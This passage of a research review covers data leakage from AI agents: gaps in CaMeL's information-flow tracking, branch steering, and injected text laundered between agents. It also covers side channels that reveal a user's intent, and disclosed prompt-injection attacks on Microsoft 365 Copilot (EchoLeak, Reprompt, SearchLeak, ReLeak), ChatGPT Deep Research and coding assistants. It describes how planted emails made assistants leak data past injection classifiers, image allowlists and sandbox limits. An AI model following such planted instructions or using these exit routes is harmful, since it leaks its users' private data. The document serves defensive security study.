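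Garby and colleagues found a case that CaMeL's tracking misses. A program can set a value and then change it only if a condition on the secret is true. If the condition is false, the value doesn't change, so the interpreter doesn't add the secret's label to it. But the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false, and the program can still pass it on as public. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

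LLMbda deals with it by stopping a program that is about to change public data under a secret condition. Stopping can itself reveal up to one bit, which a termination-insensitive guarantee allows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL's interpreter for its own system, accepts that its version has the same gap and calls fixing it important future work.

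The other leak Garby and colleagues describe comes from the loop CaMeL uses to retry failed plans. The loop runs outside the interpreter, where no labels apply. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Leaking one bit would be tolerable, but enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, which reduces the leak but provides no formal guarantee.

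There are several ways to deal with this:

- **Practise first.** Garby and colleagues' agent tries out its program on artificial data, and touches the real data only once the program works.
- **Do not retry.** The system that Peters-Gill and colleagues built gives up after a failure, so it does not have this leak. It may also give up on some tasks that a second attempt would have completed.
- **Check the plan before running it.** Nikolaou and colleagues add a step to CaMeL that rejects unsafe plans before the agent calls any tool. A rejection at this stage cannot depend on private data that the tools would have returned. But rules about actual values or permitted readers still have to wait until the program runs.

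These leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text, so the attacker cannot add a revealing condition to it. The attack works only if the program already contains such a condition or the attacker can influence the user's request. Garby and colleagues found the leaks by studying how the interpreter works, and their examples show what the design permits, not how often leaks occur. The leaks are still a serious failing in a guarantee of secrecy, because ordinary programs often contain conditions.

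Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, list further side channels and propose a fix for each.

| What depends on the secret | What an outsider may notice | Proposed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How many times a step repeats | The number of requests in a website's log | Use strict mode for such steps, cap the repeats or combine the requests into one |
| Whether an error occurs | Whether the agent's later actions change | Return errors as ordinary results, and do the same work in either case |
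| How long a step takes | The delay before the next request | Remove precise clocks, and make every step last as long as the slowest case |

They report no tests of these fixes. Making every call to a language model last as long as the slowest would noticeably delay the agent, because calls vary widely in length. Combining requests hides how many there were, but the size of the combined request may still reveal the number. Tallam and Miller also called for a computer-checked proof that CaMeL has noninterference. Garby and colleagues have since supplied a proof of termination-insensitive noninterference for LLMbda, but it does not apply to CaMeL.

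### Branch steering

An attacker who cannot add a step to a plan may still influence which of its steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, call this branch steering. In these agents, the privileged model writes a plan with many branches, and a quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which one applies. A misleading advertisement, for example, can cause the quarantined model to report a button that is not there. The agent then follows a branch that the privileged model wrote for a legitimate purpose.

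The number of branches depends heavily on the task. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 3.7 branches, compared with about 40 in the researchers' best design for screen-based agents. At each branch, untrusted text can affect the agent's behaviour, and an outsider may be able to see the result.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. One compares the screen with the web page's underlying structure, and the other uses a second, independent model to check the first model's output. They also developed attacks that show the limits of each. They expect any defence of this kind to reduce the risk rather than remove it, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. Policies are easier to write for an agent with well-defined tools such as "search mail".

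Branch steering is mainly a failure of integrity, but it can also reveal information. A hijacked quarantined model could choose a branch based on private data it has read, which would leak one bit, just as the secret-dependent tool call does in Microsoft's example. Strict mode can prevent this if the private data is labeled correctly and a policy covers the lookup.

### When agents pass work to each other

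CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents share a task, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three GPT-5.2 agents. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. The researchers asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and placed an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

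The coordinating agent never showed the planted text to its own privileged model, but included it in a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent wrote a plan that sent the applicants' data to both addresses. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They proved that, under mild assumptions, if one of the agents has a tool that returns untrusted data, there is always some request that allows this.

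Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter ensures that one agent's instructions to another don't depend on anything a tool has returned. Agents pass any material that does depend on tool output as named values. These values keep their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees them.

The researchers tested multi-CaMeL with five models, running 949 attacked tasks for each model and design. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the low rates with CaMeL may partly reflect how easy the attacks were.

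The tests also ran without policies on where data may go, so the 0.0% measures how well multi-CaMeL prevents hijacked actions, not how well it keeps secrets. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL does not meet the standard Garby and colleagues set for LLMbda, because untrusted data can still affect which branch the agents take and change what outsiders see. Developers can add policies on who may read data, since data keeps its labels when it moves between agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues have not reported tests with such policies.

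## Can an observer infer a user's intentions without reading their files?

Without planting anything for the agent to read, an attacker can still work out what the user is doing by watching the agent's searches, the websites it visits or its traffic with the model. The designs in the previous section offer little protection against this, because the agent is doing what its user asked. Even a proof of noninterference covers only the outputs included in its formal model.

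What an observer can learn depends on where he is watching from.

| Observer's position | Who could hold it | What he sees | What researchers have inferred from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's searches arrive | A search provider, a proxy that logs traffic, a browser extension | The text of each search | The question behind the research, and some private facts |
| Between the agent and the web | An internet provider, a workplace firewall, a VPN provider, a government | The names of the sites, and the times and sizes of the transfers | The general task, and some personal traits |
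| Between the user and the model | An internet provider, someone on the same Wi-Fi, a government | The sizes and timing of encrypted messages | Whether a conversation is about a chosen topic |
| On the processor that runs the model | Another program on the same processor | How long his own calculations take | Whether the agent has to ask before acting |

### Why agents reveal more than people do

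A person looking into a company might open a few pages over an afternoon, with unrelated browsing in between. A research agent splits the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and uses the results to choose its next search. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that such agents visit 70 to 140 domains (website names, such as wikipedia.org) per task in a short burst. The average was between 65 and 78 in tests with single questions, and 144 in tests with simulated users who asked many questions over a week.

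These visits come close together and serve one purpose, so an observer can easily separate them from other browsing. They also reveal more together than they would separately. If the analyst's assistant visits a small brewer's investor page, then the competition regulator's site, then a guide to takeover rules, the sequence suggests that the fund expects a bid for the brewer.

Inferring a user's intentions without reading their files is an example of the mosaic effect, in which harmless fragments combine to reveal a secret. The idea is older than AI agents. David Pozen wrote in 2005 about its role in American disputes over national security and freedom of information.

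### What searches give away

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in agents that combine a company's private documents with web searches. They wrote 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which each answer is needed for the next question. Most chains switch between private documents and the web. The companies are fictional, and the "web" is a fixed collection of real pages.

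In one example, an agent searches the web twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a retailer called Lee's Market. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and then searches for something else that reached 15%. An observer who sees all three searches can guess that the 15% in the last one is the retailer's growth figure.

The observer in these tests was a language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash. It received the agent's web searches in order, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. In the test for leaked intent, it listed its guesses at the questions the agent was researching. A separate call to the same model scored the list from 1 to 5 for how accurately it matched the real question. A run counted as leaking intent only if it scored near the top of this scale.

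The observer also tried to recover private facts. In one test, it answered questions about the documents, such as how many job applications the company received in one quarter. In a harder test, it had to state facts about the company without any questions to guide it. The table shows the results for six open models. The "private fact" column counts runs in which the observer got at least one fact fully or partly right in either test.

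| Model | Solved the whole task | Leaked intent | Leaked a private fact | Leaked intent despite a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 51.1% | 34.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 35.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 14.9% |

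For five of the six models, the observer worked out the user's intent more often than he recovered any private fact. He stated exact facts without a guiding question even less often, in 2% to 15% of runs. Gemma4 solved the most tasks and leaked fewer private facts than any other model, so an agent does not have to leak to be useful. Chroma Context-1 also leaked relatively little, but solved few tasks.

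These rates describe a stress test rather than ordinary office use. The observer saw every search for one task, in order, with no other searches mixed in. Gurung and colleagues also kept a linking question only if trial searches for it mentioned the previous answer, which made leaks more likely. An observer who collected a year of the fund's searches might infer its trading strategy, but the researchers tested only single tasks.

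A search provider can already see the searches it handles. An outsider would have to obtain the provider's logs, or control a proxy or browser extension that the searches pass through.

### Teaching an agent to search discreetly

Gurung and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the leakage, mostly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen model in the table above.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Solved the whole task | Web searches per task | Leaked intent | Leaked a private fact |
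|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 34.0% |
| Original, with a privacy instruction | 44.5% | 3.2 | 39.1% | 25.5% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 7.4 | 63.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 5.1 | 24.2% | 6.5% |
| Privacy-trained, with a filter for names seen in private documents | 57.5% | 5.2 | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Privacy-trained, with a filter for all names | 52.6% | 5.7 | 4.7% | 1.1% |

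The privacy instruction, which warned the agent that its searches might leak information, reduced leakage mainly by making the agent search less. As a result, this model solved fewer tasks. Training the agent only to solve tasks increased leakage, partly because it learned to search more.

The privacy training used a second, small model to estimate how much each batch of searches would reveal, both alone and combined with earlier batches. The higher of the two estimates determined how much reward the agent lost. The agent learned to leave out identifying details, and named the company in 17% of its web searches, compared with 43% for the original model. The share of tasks it solved was about one percentage point lower than with training for the task alone.

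The agent leaked private facts in 6.5% of runs when the researchers based the penalty on the combined estimate, and in 15.1% when they penalised each batch only for what it revealed by itself. This supports the idea of the mosaic effect, since checking one batch at a time misses some of what an observer can piece together.

The filters removed names and similar details from each search before it left the company. Removing only the details that had appeared in private documents barely affected how many tasks the agent solved. Removing all of them hid much more of the user's intent, but the agent's success rate fell by about 5 percentage points, presumably because some searches no longer included what it was looking for.

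How well the training hides intent depends heavily on which model is guessing. On a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers replaced StepFun with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, as both observer and judge. After privacy training, Opus found leaked intent in 76% of runs, whereas StepFun had found it in 19%. Opus may be a better guesser, a more lenient judge or both, and the test cannot separate these explanations because Opus did both jobs. Opus found leaked private facts in 52% of runs before the training and 14% after, so the training seems to hide what a company's documents contain much better than what the company wants to know.

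### What a list of websites gives away

Jeong and colleagues gave their observer less information. Websites generally encrypt their pages, so an internet provider cannot read them or see which page someone opens. But it can usually see the domain, because the user's computer looks up the name and sends it again when connecting. The provider also sees when each visit happens and how much data is transferred.

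The study concerns agents that run on the user's own computer. People may choose these for privacy, since a local agent can keep their questions from an AI company. But the agent's web visits go through the user's internet connection. If the agent runs on a company's servers, as OpenAI's Deep Research does, someone watching the user's connection sees only traffic to that company.

The researchers gave agents questions from public collections and recorded the domains each agent visited. A language model then tried to reconstruct each question from the list of domains, after seeing five other questions with their lists.

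An observer's guess at a user's question can be useful even if the wording is wrong. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a user asks for a comparison of Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads, and the observer guesses a question about work visas in southern Europe. Both questions would send an agent to similar government sites. The researchers therefore devised OBELS, short for Ontology-aware Behavioral Leakage Score. It breaks a question into its purpose (such as comparing), the type of source it needs (such as visa rules) and its subject (such as Italy). GPT-4 then compares the real question with the guess and gives four scores between 0 and 1.

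| OBELS score | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The purpose of the two questions | 0.77 |
| Domain-type equivalence | The kinds of site or service they need | 0.74 |
| Semantic equivalence | Their subjects | 0.52 |
| Entity granularity tolerance | Whether differences in detail, such as "Italy" and "Rome", leave the meaning intact | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a prompt. This figure refers to the average similarity scores for purpose and type of source, so it does not mean that the observer reconstructed 73% of the questions. The scores come from 20 test questions and from GPT Researcher, the open-source agent that leaked most. On a harder collection of questions, the same two scores were 0.59 and 0.62, and two other open-source agents scored between 0.54 and 0.63.

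OBELS is also a generous measure, because GPT-4 had instructions to be lenient with partial matches. An observer who saw only 2% of the domains still scored 0.35 for purpose and 0.41 for type of source. A separate score, for whether the guessed question would lead an agent to do the same task, was 0.42 with all the domains visible and 0.10 with 2%. The list of domains therefore reveals a good deal, but more about the general kind of task than about its exact subject.

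The attack also worked with incomplete information. With only 40% of the domains visible, the scores for purpose and type of source were 0.77 and 0.70, almost the same as before. They fell clearly only when the observer saw 10% of the domains or fewer. One agent's records included visits to advertising and tracking services, as a real observer's would, and simple filters removed many of these. Adding the times of the visits did not consistently improve the results, so the names of the sites seem to matter more than the timing.

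### Building a profile over a week

Jeong and colleagues tested whether an observer could also learn about the user. They simulated people with 32 known traits, such as age, religion and occupation. Each simulated person asked an agent 21 to 35 questions over seven sessions, and the researchers worked five of the person's traits into the questions. A language model then tried to guess all 32 traits from the domains.

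For most of these people, 12 to 14 guesses came close to the truth, scoring above 0.7 out of 1, and the highest number was 19. With only three sessions, the number was usually 6 to 10, so an observer learns more by watching longer.

Some of these scores overstate how much the browsing revealed. The most accurate guesses were about whether the person had health insurance (0.98) and whether they had served in the military (0.90). Someone who had seen no browsing could often get these right by assuming that an American is insured and not a veteran. Employment status (0.88) is better evidence of a leak because it has more possible values. Guesses about traits that the researchers had not put into the questions were less accurate, but often still scored above 0.5.

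### Decoys and fewer visits

Jeong and colleagues tested two defences. One runs decoy questions alongside the real one, so that the observer sees a mixture of visits. With five decoys, the score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and the score for type of source from 0.74 to 0.59. Shuffling all the visits together unexpectedly helped the observer, raising these scores to 0.65 and 0.70. Decoys reduced the median accuracy for personal traits related to work by 24%, but made no difference for habits and lifestyle.

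Each decoy is a full research task, so using five decoys means running six tasks to answer one question. The researchers acknowledge that this takes extra time and bandwidth, but they measured only part of the increase.

The other defence is to visit fewer sites, for instance by relying on large general ones such as Wikipedia. This seems to reduce the quality of the agent's reports less. A language model rated the reports at 8.55 when they drew on all the domains and 8.54 when they drew on a tenth of them, so many of the visits had apparently added little. With a tenth of the domains, the observer's scores for purpose and type of source fell to 0.61 and 0.56.

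A VPN, which sends traffic through another company's servers, hides the domains from the internet provider. Jeong and colleagues assumed that users had no VPN and did not encrypt their domain lookups. They consider such network protections the only robust safeguard. However, the VPN company can then see what the internet provider saw, so the user has to trust the VPN company instead.

### What encrypted messages give away

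An agent that never visits the web still exchanges messages with its model, often over the internet. These messages are encrypted, but encryption hides their contents and not their size:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time so that the user can start reading at once. The sizes and arrival times of these pieces form a pattern that depends on the answer. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a conversation. An attacker only needs to observe the network traffic. Microsoft's own account of the research, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), gives as examples a state watching at an internet provider, someone on the local network and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router.

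The researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version many times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups by the sizes and timing of the messages, and tested them on versions of the money laundering question held back from training.

An observer looking for a rare topic needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or projected that for 17 of the 28 models, an observer could catch up to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

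That projection goes further than the data can support. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had raised a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 4,000. That would mean two or three false alarms for every target conversation, and the observer would still miss most of the target conversations. Microsoft warns that the amount and variety of the data limit these estimates. But the attack became more accurate with more training data, and an observer who watched the same person over many conversations could combine the evidence.

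The observer also has to choose a topic in advance, such as money laundering, and train a classifier to detect whether the analyst is discussing it. He could not use this method to discover an interest he had not thought of.

### How providers responded to Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. All the results above predate the fixes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice.

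OpenAI and Microsoft now disguise the size of each piece of an answer by adding text of random length to it. Mistral uses a similar method. The researchers tested random padding and two other remedies on GPT-4o mini, using a combined measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect.

| Remedy | Attack's score before | Attack's score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
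| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger steps |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too low to be a practical threat, although these reductions look small. The projections for rare topics partly support this view. One projection used a model on which the attack scored 93.4%. If an observer tried to catch 10% of the target conversations, about 98% of the conversations they flagged would be false alarms. But if the observer aimed for only 5%, the projection showed no false alarms.

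Other patterns in the traffic can also reveal what a user asked. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes research on speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead. The number of correct guesses affects the traffic. With the models' answers at their most varied, an observer identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent between 24% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the version of speculative decoding, compared with 2% by chance.

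### Finding out whether an agent has to ask

An observer may also want to know whether an agent is instructed to ask for approval before a consequential action or may act without asking. *PolicySniff* tests whether another program on the same graphics processor can tell which instruction an agent has. This would help an attacker pick out the agents that act without asking. It matters less for a strictly read-only agent, which has no such actions to approve.

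The agent in the study used a model that activates different parts depending on the text it has read, including its instructions. This affects how long the model occupies the processor. The observer's program repeatedly timed its own small calculations, which took longer when the model was busy. Without reading the agent's prompts or answers, the program identified which of two instructions the agent had been given. It was right 94% of the time in the main test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 89% of the time even on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either instruction.

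Few attackers could meet the conditions. The observer had to know the model, the two possible instructions, the exact tasks and the order of the requests, and no other customer could be using that part of the processor. The observer's program was also somewhat noticeable, because it raised the agent's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the program ran in a separate partition of the same processor, the observer detected nothing.

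An operator can therefore block this attack by keeping untrusted programs off the part of the processor that runs the agent. The researchers also moved the approval rule out of the model's instructions and into ordinary software that applied it afterwards. The model then did the same work under either rule, and the observer did no better than guessing.

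## What have email assistants given away?

Security researchers have repeatedly got commercial email assistants to leak private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, has the longest public record of such leaks. Researchers have disclosed attacks on it called EchoLeak (June 2025), SearchLeak (June 2026) and ReLeak (December 2026), and one called Reprompt on Microsoft's consumer Copilot (January 2026). All four were demonstrations, not thefts from customers. None needed Copilot to send an email or alter an existing record, so a rule against doing either would not have stopped them.

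### What Copilot can read and do

An email assistant is useful because it can read what its user can read. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), Copilot can draft documents, analyse spreadsheets and summarise emails and meetings. Depending on its permissions, it can also search the user's mail, chats and work files. For the analyst at the investment fund, that could include her overnight mail, a colleague's message about a planned trade and the spreadsheet of holdings.

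Copilot finds this material through retrieval-augmented generation. When the user asks a question, the software searches her data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The search includes unopened mail, so a stranger's email can reach the model before she sees it. Companies often train staff not to open suspicious messages, but that doesn't help against this kind of attack.

The restrictions on such an assistant mostly limit its actions. It typically drafts messages but leaves the user to send them, and it cannot open files the user may not open. Copilot can also save new documents in the company's own storage and run short programs in a sandbox, so it is not strictly read-only. Microsoft promised in its documentation that the sandbox had no network access.

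That left images and links in Copilot's answers as the obvious ways to get data out. Researchers later found that data could also leave through the documents and, despite Microsoft's promise, through the sandbox.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 11 June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the team considered it the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, Copilot followed instructions hidden in it and leaked private data through an image that loaded automatically.

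The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company got the model to use data that only insiders should see.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier, a filter that removes links, and a list of approved sites from which the chat window could load images. The list failed because it included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from elsewhere, much as Claude Cowork's list let files out through Anthropic's own service.

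Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because the flaw was in a product on the market, not because criminals used it. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory under the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists it as fully fixed and not exploited. techwormom.pages.dev, a copy of a technology news site, dates the discovery to January 2025, which would mean the fix took up to five months.

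### Reprompt

Reprompt, which the data security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The victim had to click a link, but did not have to type a question or connect any other service to Copilot. According to Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an attacker could ask for information such as a summary of the files the victim had opened that day, where they lived and what holidays they had planned.

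Such answers could reveal a user's intentions and help with reconnaissance, as well as exposing what documents contain.

An attacker using Reprompt could also adapt his requests during the attack, whereas with EchoLeak he had to decide what to ask for before sending his email. His server supplied further instructions after the victim clicked the link, so nobody could tell from the link what he would take. Varonis warned that security tools on the user's own computer therefore could not detect the theft.

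*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious document gave an outsider a live connection to the victim's Copilot session, so the outsider could read each answer before choosing the next question.

According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026.

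### SearchLeak

Varonis disclosed a similar attack on the business version of Copilot on 15 June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists emails, meeting details, private company files and one-time login codes among the data an attacker could steal. The victim had to click a link, but it went to a genuine Microsoft address, so checking where it led would not have helped.

SearchLeak combined a flaw specific to AI with two web security bugs of a kind that developers have dealt with for years. Each of the three weaknesses made the next one possible, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. Fixing any one of them should therefore have broken the chain. A company can make an assistant safer through conventional security work, even if nobody knows how to make a model ignore every injection.

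Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, before Varonis published.

### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team behind EchoLeak had found three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team was by then called Cato AI Labs, because the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question and followed the attacker's instructions, using whatever data the victim was allowed to see.

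Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that all three attacks got past Microsoft's protection against injections. Copilot did not follow blunt commands, but it could still treat planted instructions as legitimate requests. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed the data on to an outside server. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar route but required a click. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, but Cato reported its own attacks between 29 July and 20 August, so the fix evidently left some version of this route open.

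Copilot put confidential data in a link and saved the link in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Microsoft's background processing then followed the link, so the user never had to open the file. In Cato's tests, the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). In the Copilot Cowork case described earlier, data left only when the user opened a message, so a cautious user had a chance to avoid the leak.

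**Code sandbox.** Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox sent data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that the sandbox had no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Businesses can give the same code tool to agents they build with Microsoft's software, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

Cato's researchers directed AI agents that helped find the attacks by writing test cases, studying Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. A criminal could presumably use agents the same way.

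### Severity and time to fix

The attacks differed in what the victim had to do and in how long Microsoft took to fix them.

| Attack | What the victim had to do | Data exposed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Anything in Copilot's context | Up to about five months after discovery |
| Reprompt | Click a link | Recent files, home location, holiday plans | About five months after the report |
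| SearchLeak | Click a link | Emails, login codes, meeting details, files | Fixed about two weeks or less before disclosure |
| ReLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential information from emails | About 4 to 16 weeks after the report |

The range for ReLeak covers three fixes. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Counting from Cato's reports, the sandbox, which was the most direct exit, took between four and seven weeks to fix, and the other two took between 12 and 16.

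Microsoft's advisory scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, but Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists it at 7.5. The breakdown of the lower score rates the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as none, so EchoLeak was a serious flaw even though it didn't let an attacker change anything.

According to Expert Insights, Varonis called the SearchLeak flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft's score was lower because the victim had to click. The US database assessed the flaw as needing no action from the victim, which is hard to reconcile with Varonis's description of a one-click attack. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than Intruder's listing did and SearchLeak lower than the US database did, so these two cases don't suggest that the company systematically plays down its own flaws.

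Only one of the ReLeak flaws had a confirmed public score when Cato published. The sandbox flaw received 8.6, up from an initial 7.4.

### ShadowLeak and who can detect a leak

Cato knows of no customer who lost data through ReLeak, and Microsoft's advisory lists EchoLeak as not exploited. This is less reassuring if a theft could have gone unnoticed.

The security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak in September 2025, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. While working through the user's mail, the agent read an email with hidden instructions, collected personal information from the mailbox and sent it to an outside server. This was also a researchers' demonstration, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published.

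| | Copilot in ReLeak | Deep Research in ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant could read | The user's mail, chats and work files | The connected mailbox and the web |
| What its design ruled out | Reading beyond the user's permissions, and network access from the sandbox | Sending mail from the connected account |
| Exit | Images, generated files and the sandbox | Web requests |
| What leaked | Confidential information from emails | Personal information from emails |
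| Where the data left from | The user's browser or Microsoft's servers | OpenAI's servers |

The last row determines who can detect the theft. When data leaves through an image in the answer, the user's browser makes the first request, which an employer that monitors its network can record and perhaps block. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so it never crossed the employer's network or appeared in the user's browser. Google could see that the agent was reading the mailbox, but the user had authorised that. Apart from the attacker, only OpenAI could see the data leave.

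This also changes who can prevent the theft. An employer can stop its browsers from loading outside images, but that would not have stopped ShadowLeak. A check on what Deep Research sends out has to run on OpenAI's side.

ReLeak shows that Copilot's customers can face the same difficulty. Microsoft's servers followed the links in the generated files, and the sandbox sent its data without involving the user's browser. The image route did use the browser, but it would also have been hard to spot because the request went through Bing, which many employees use every day.

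Some evidence would remain. Nexo Causal suggests comparing the outside emails a company received, Copilot's searches of mailboxes and files, any image addresses in its answers, and the browser's requests to outside sites. If a suspicious email, an ordinary question and an outgoing request match, an investigator can reconstruct the data's path. But for the generated files and the sandbox, the outgoing request would be in Microsoft's records rather than the customer's.

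The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none happened. It does show that no attack was large or careless enough for someone to discover and report it. Criminals may also have had easier ways to steal email, such as fake login pages.

### Has Copilot become safer?

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. In Cato's view, the underlying problem is that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Cato sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about flaws like these. But its main evidence is hard to dismiss, because an unread email could still start a theft more than a year after the same team disclosed EchoLeak.

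Microsoft fixed all three flaws before Cato published. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and no company stayed exposed by updating late. Microsoft handled EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same way. *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the Microsoft Security Response Center's advisory on another flaw called CoSnitch, also requires no action from customers. However, customers have little way to test a fix themselves and must largely rely on Microsoft's assurance that it works.

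Cato and Microsoft are partly judging different things. Cato is concerned that an attacker can still hijack Copilot. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects the user's security, so by its standard it matters most whether the attacker gets any information out.

EchoLeak sent data out through an image, and SearchLeak and ReLeak both used a similar route through Bing. ReLeak also had two other routes, which relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Microsoft has closed each route after researchers reported it, but it has also added features that opened new ones.

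We can't tell from the successful attacks alone whether Copilot has become harder to exploit. Microsoft changed its defences after EchoLeak, and Cato needed automated testing to refine its new attacks, which may mean simpler attempts no longer worked. To measure progress, someone would have to publish how many attempts failed and how much effort a successful attack took in 2025 and in 2026.

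## What have coding assistants given away?

Coding assistants have leaked private source code, passwords and descriptions of unfixed security flaws. Some of these leaks used the same routes as the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, such as images in an answer, while others involved no attacker.

In 2025, security researchers demonstrated leaks from three kinds of coding assistant: a chat window on a code-hosting site, a command-line agent, and an assistant connected to a database.

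| Design | What it could read | What was barred | Exit | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on a code-hosting site (GitLab Duo, GitHub Copilot Chat) | Any code and discussion open to the user | Reading beyond the user's permissions, and on GitHub, loading outside images | Images in the answer | Private code, cloud keys, an unpatched flaw |
| Command-line agent (Claude Code) | Files in the project | Running most commands without approval | Commands on a list of safe ones | Keys on the developer's computer |
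| Database connection (Supabase) | Every table | Nothing in the demonstration, but all changes in read-only mode | A text field the attacker could see | Access tokens |

### Chat assistants on GitLab and GitHub

GitLab and GitHub store each software project's code and history in a repository. Anyone can comment on a public repository or propose a change to it, but only invited people can see a private one. A chat assistant on these sites has the same access as its user, so it may read a stranger's comment on a public project while also being able to read the user's private code.

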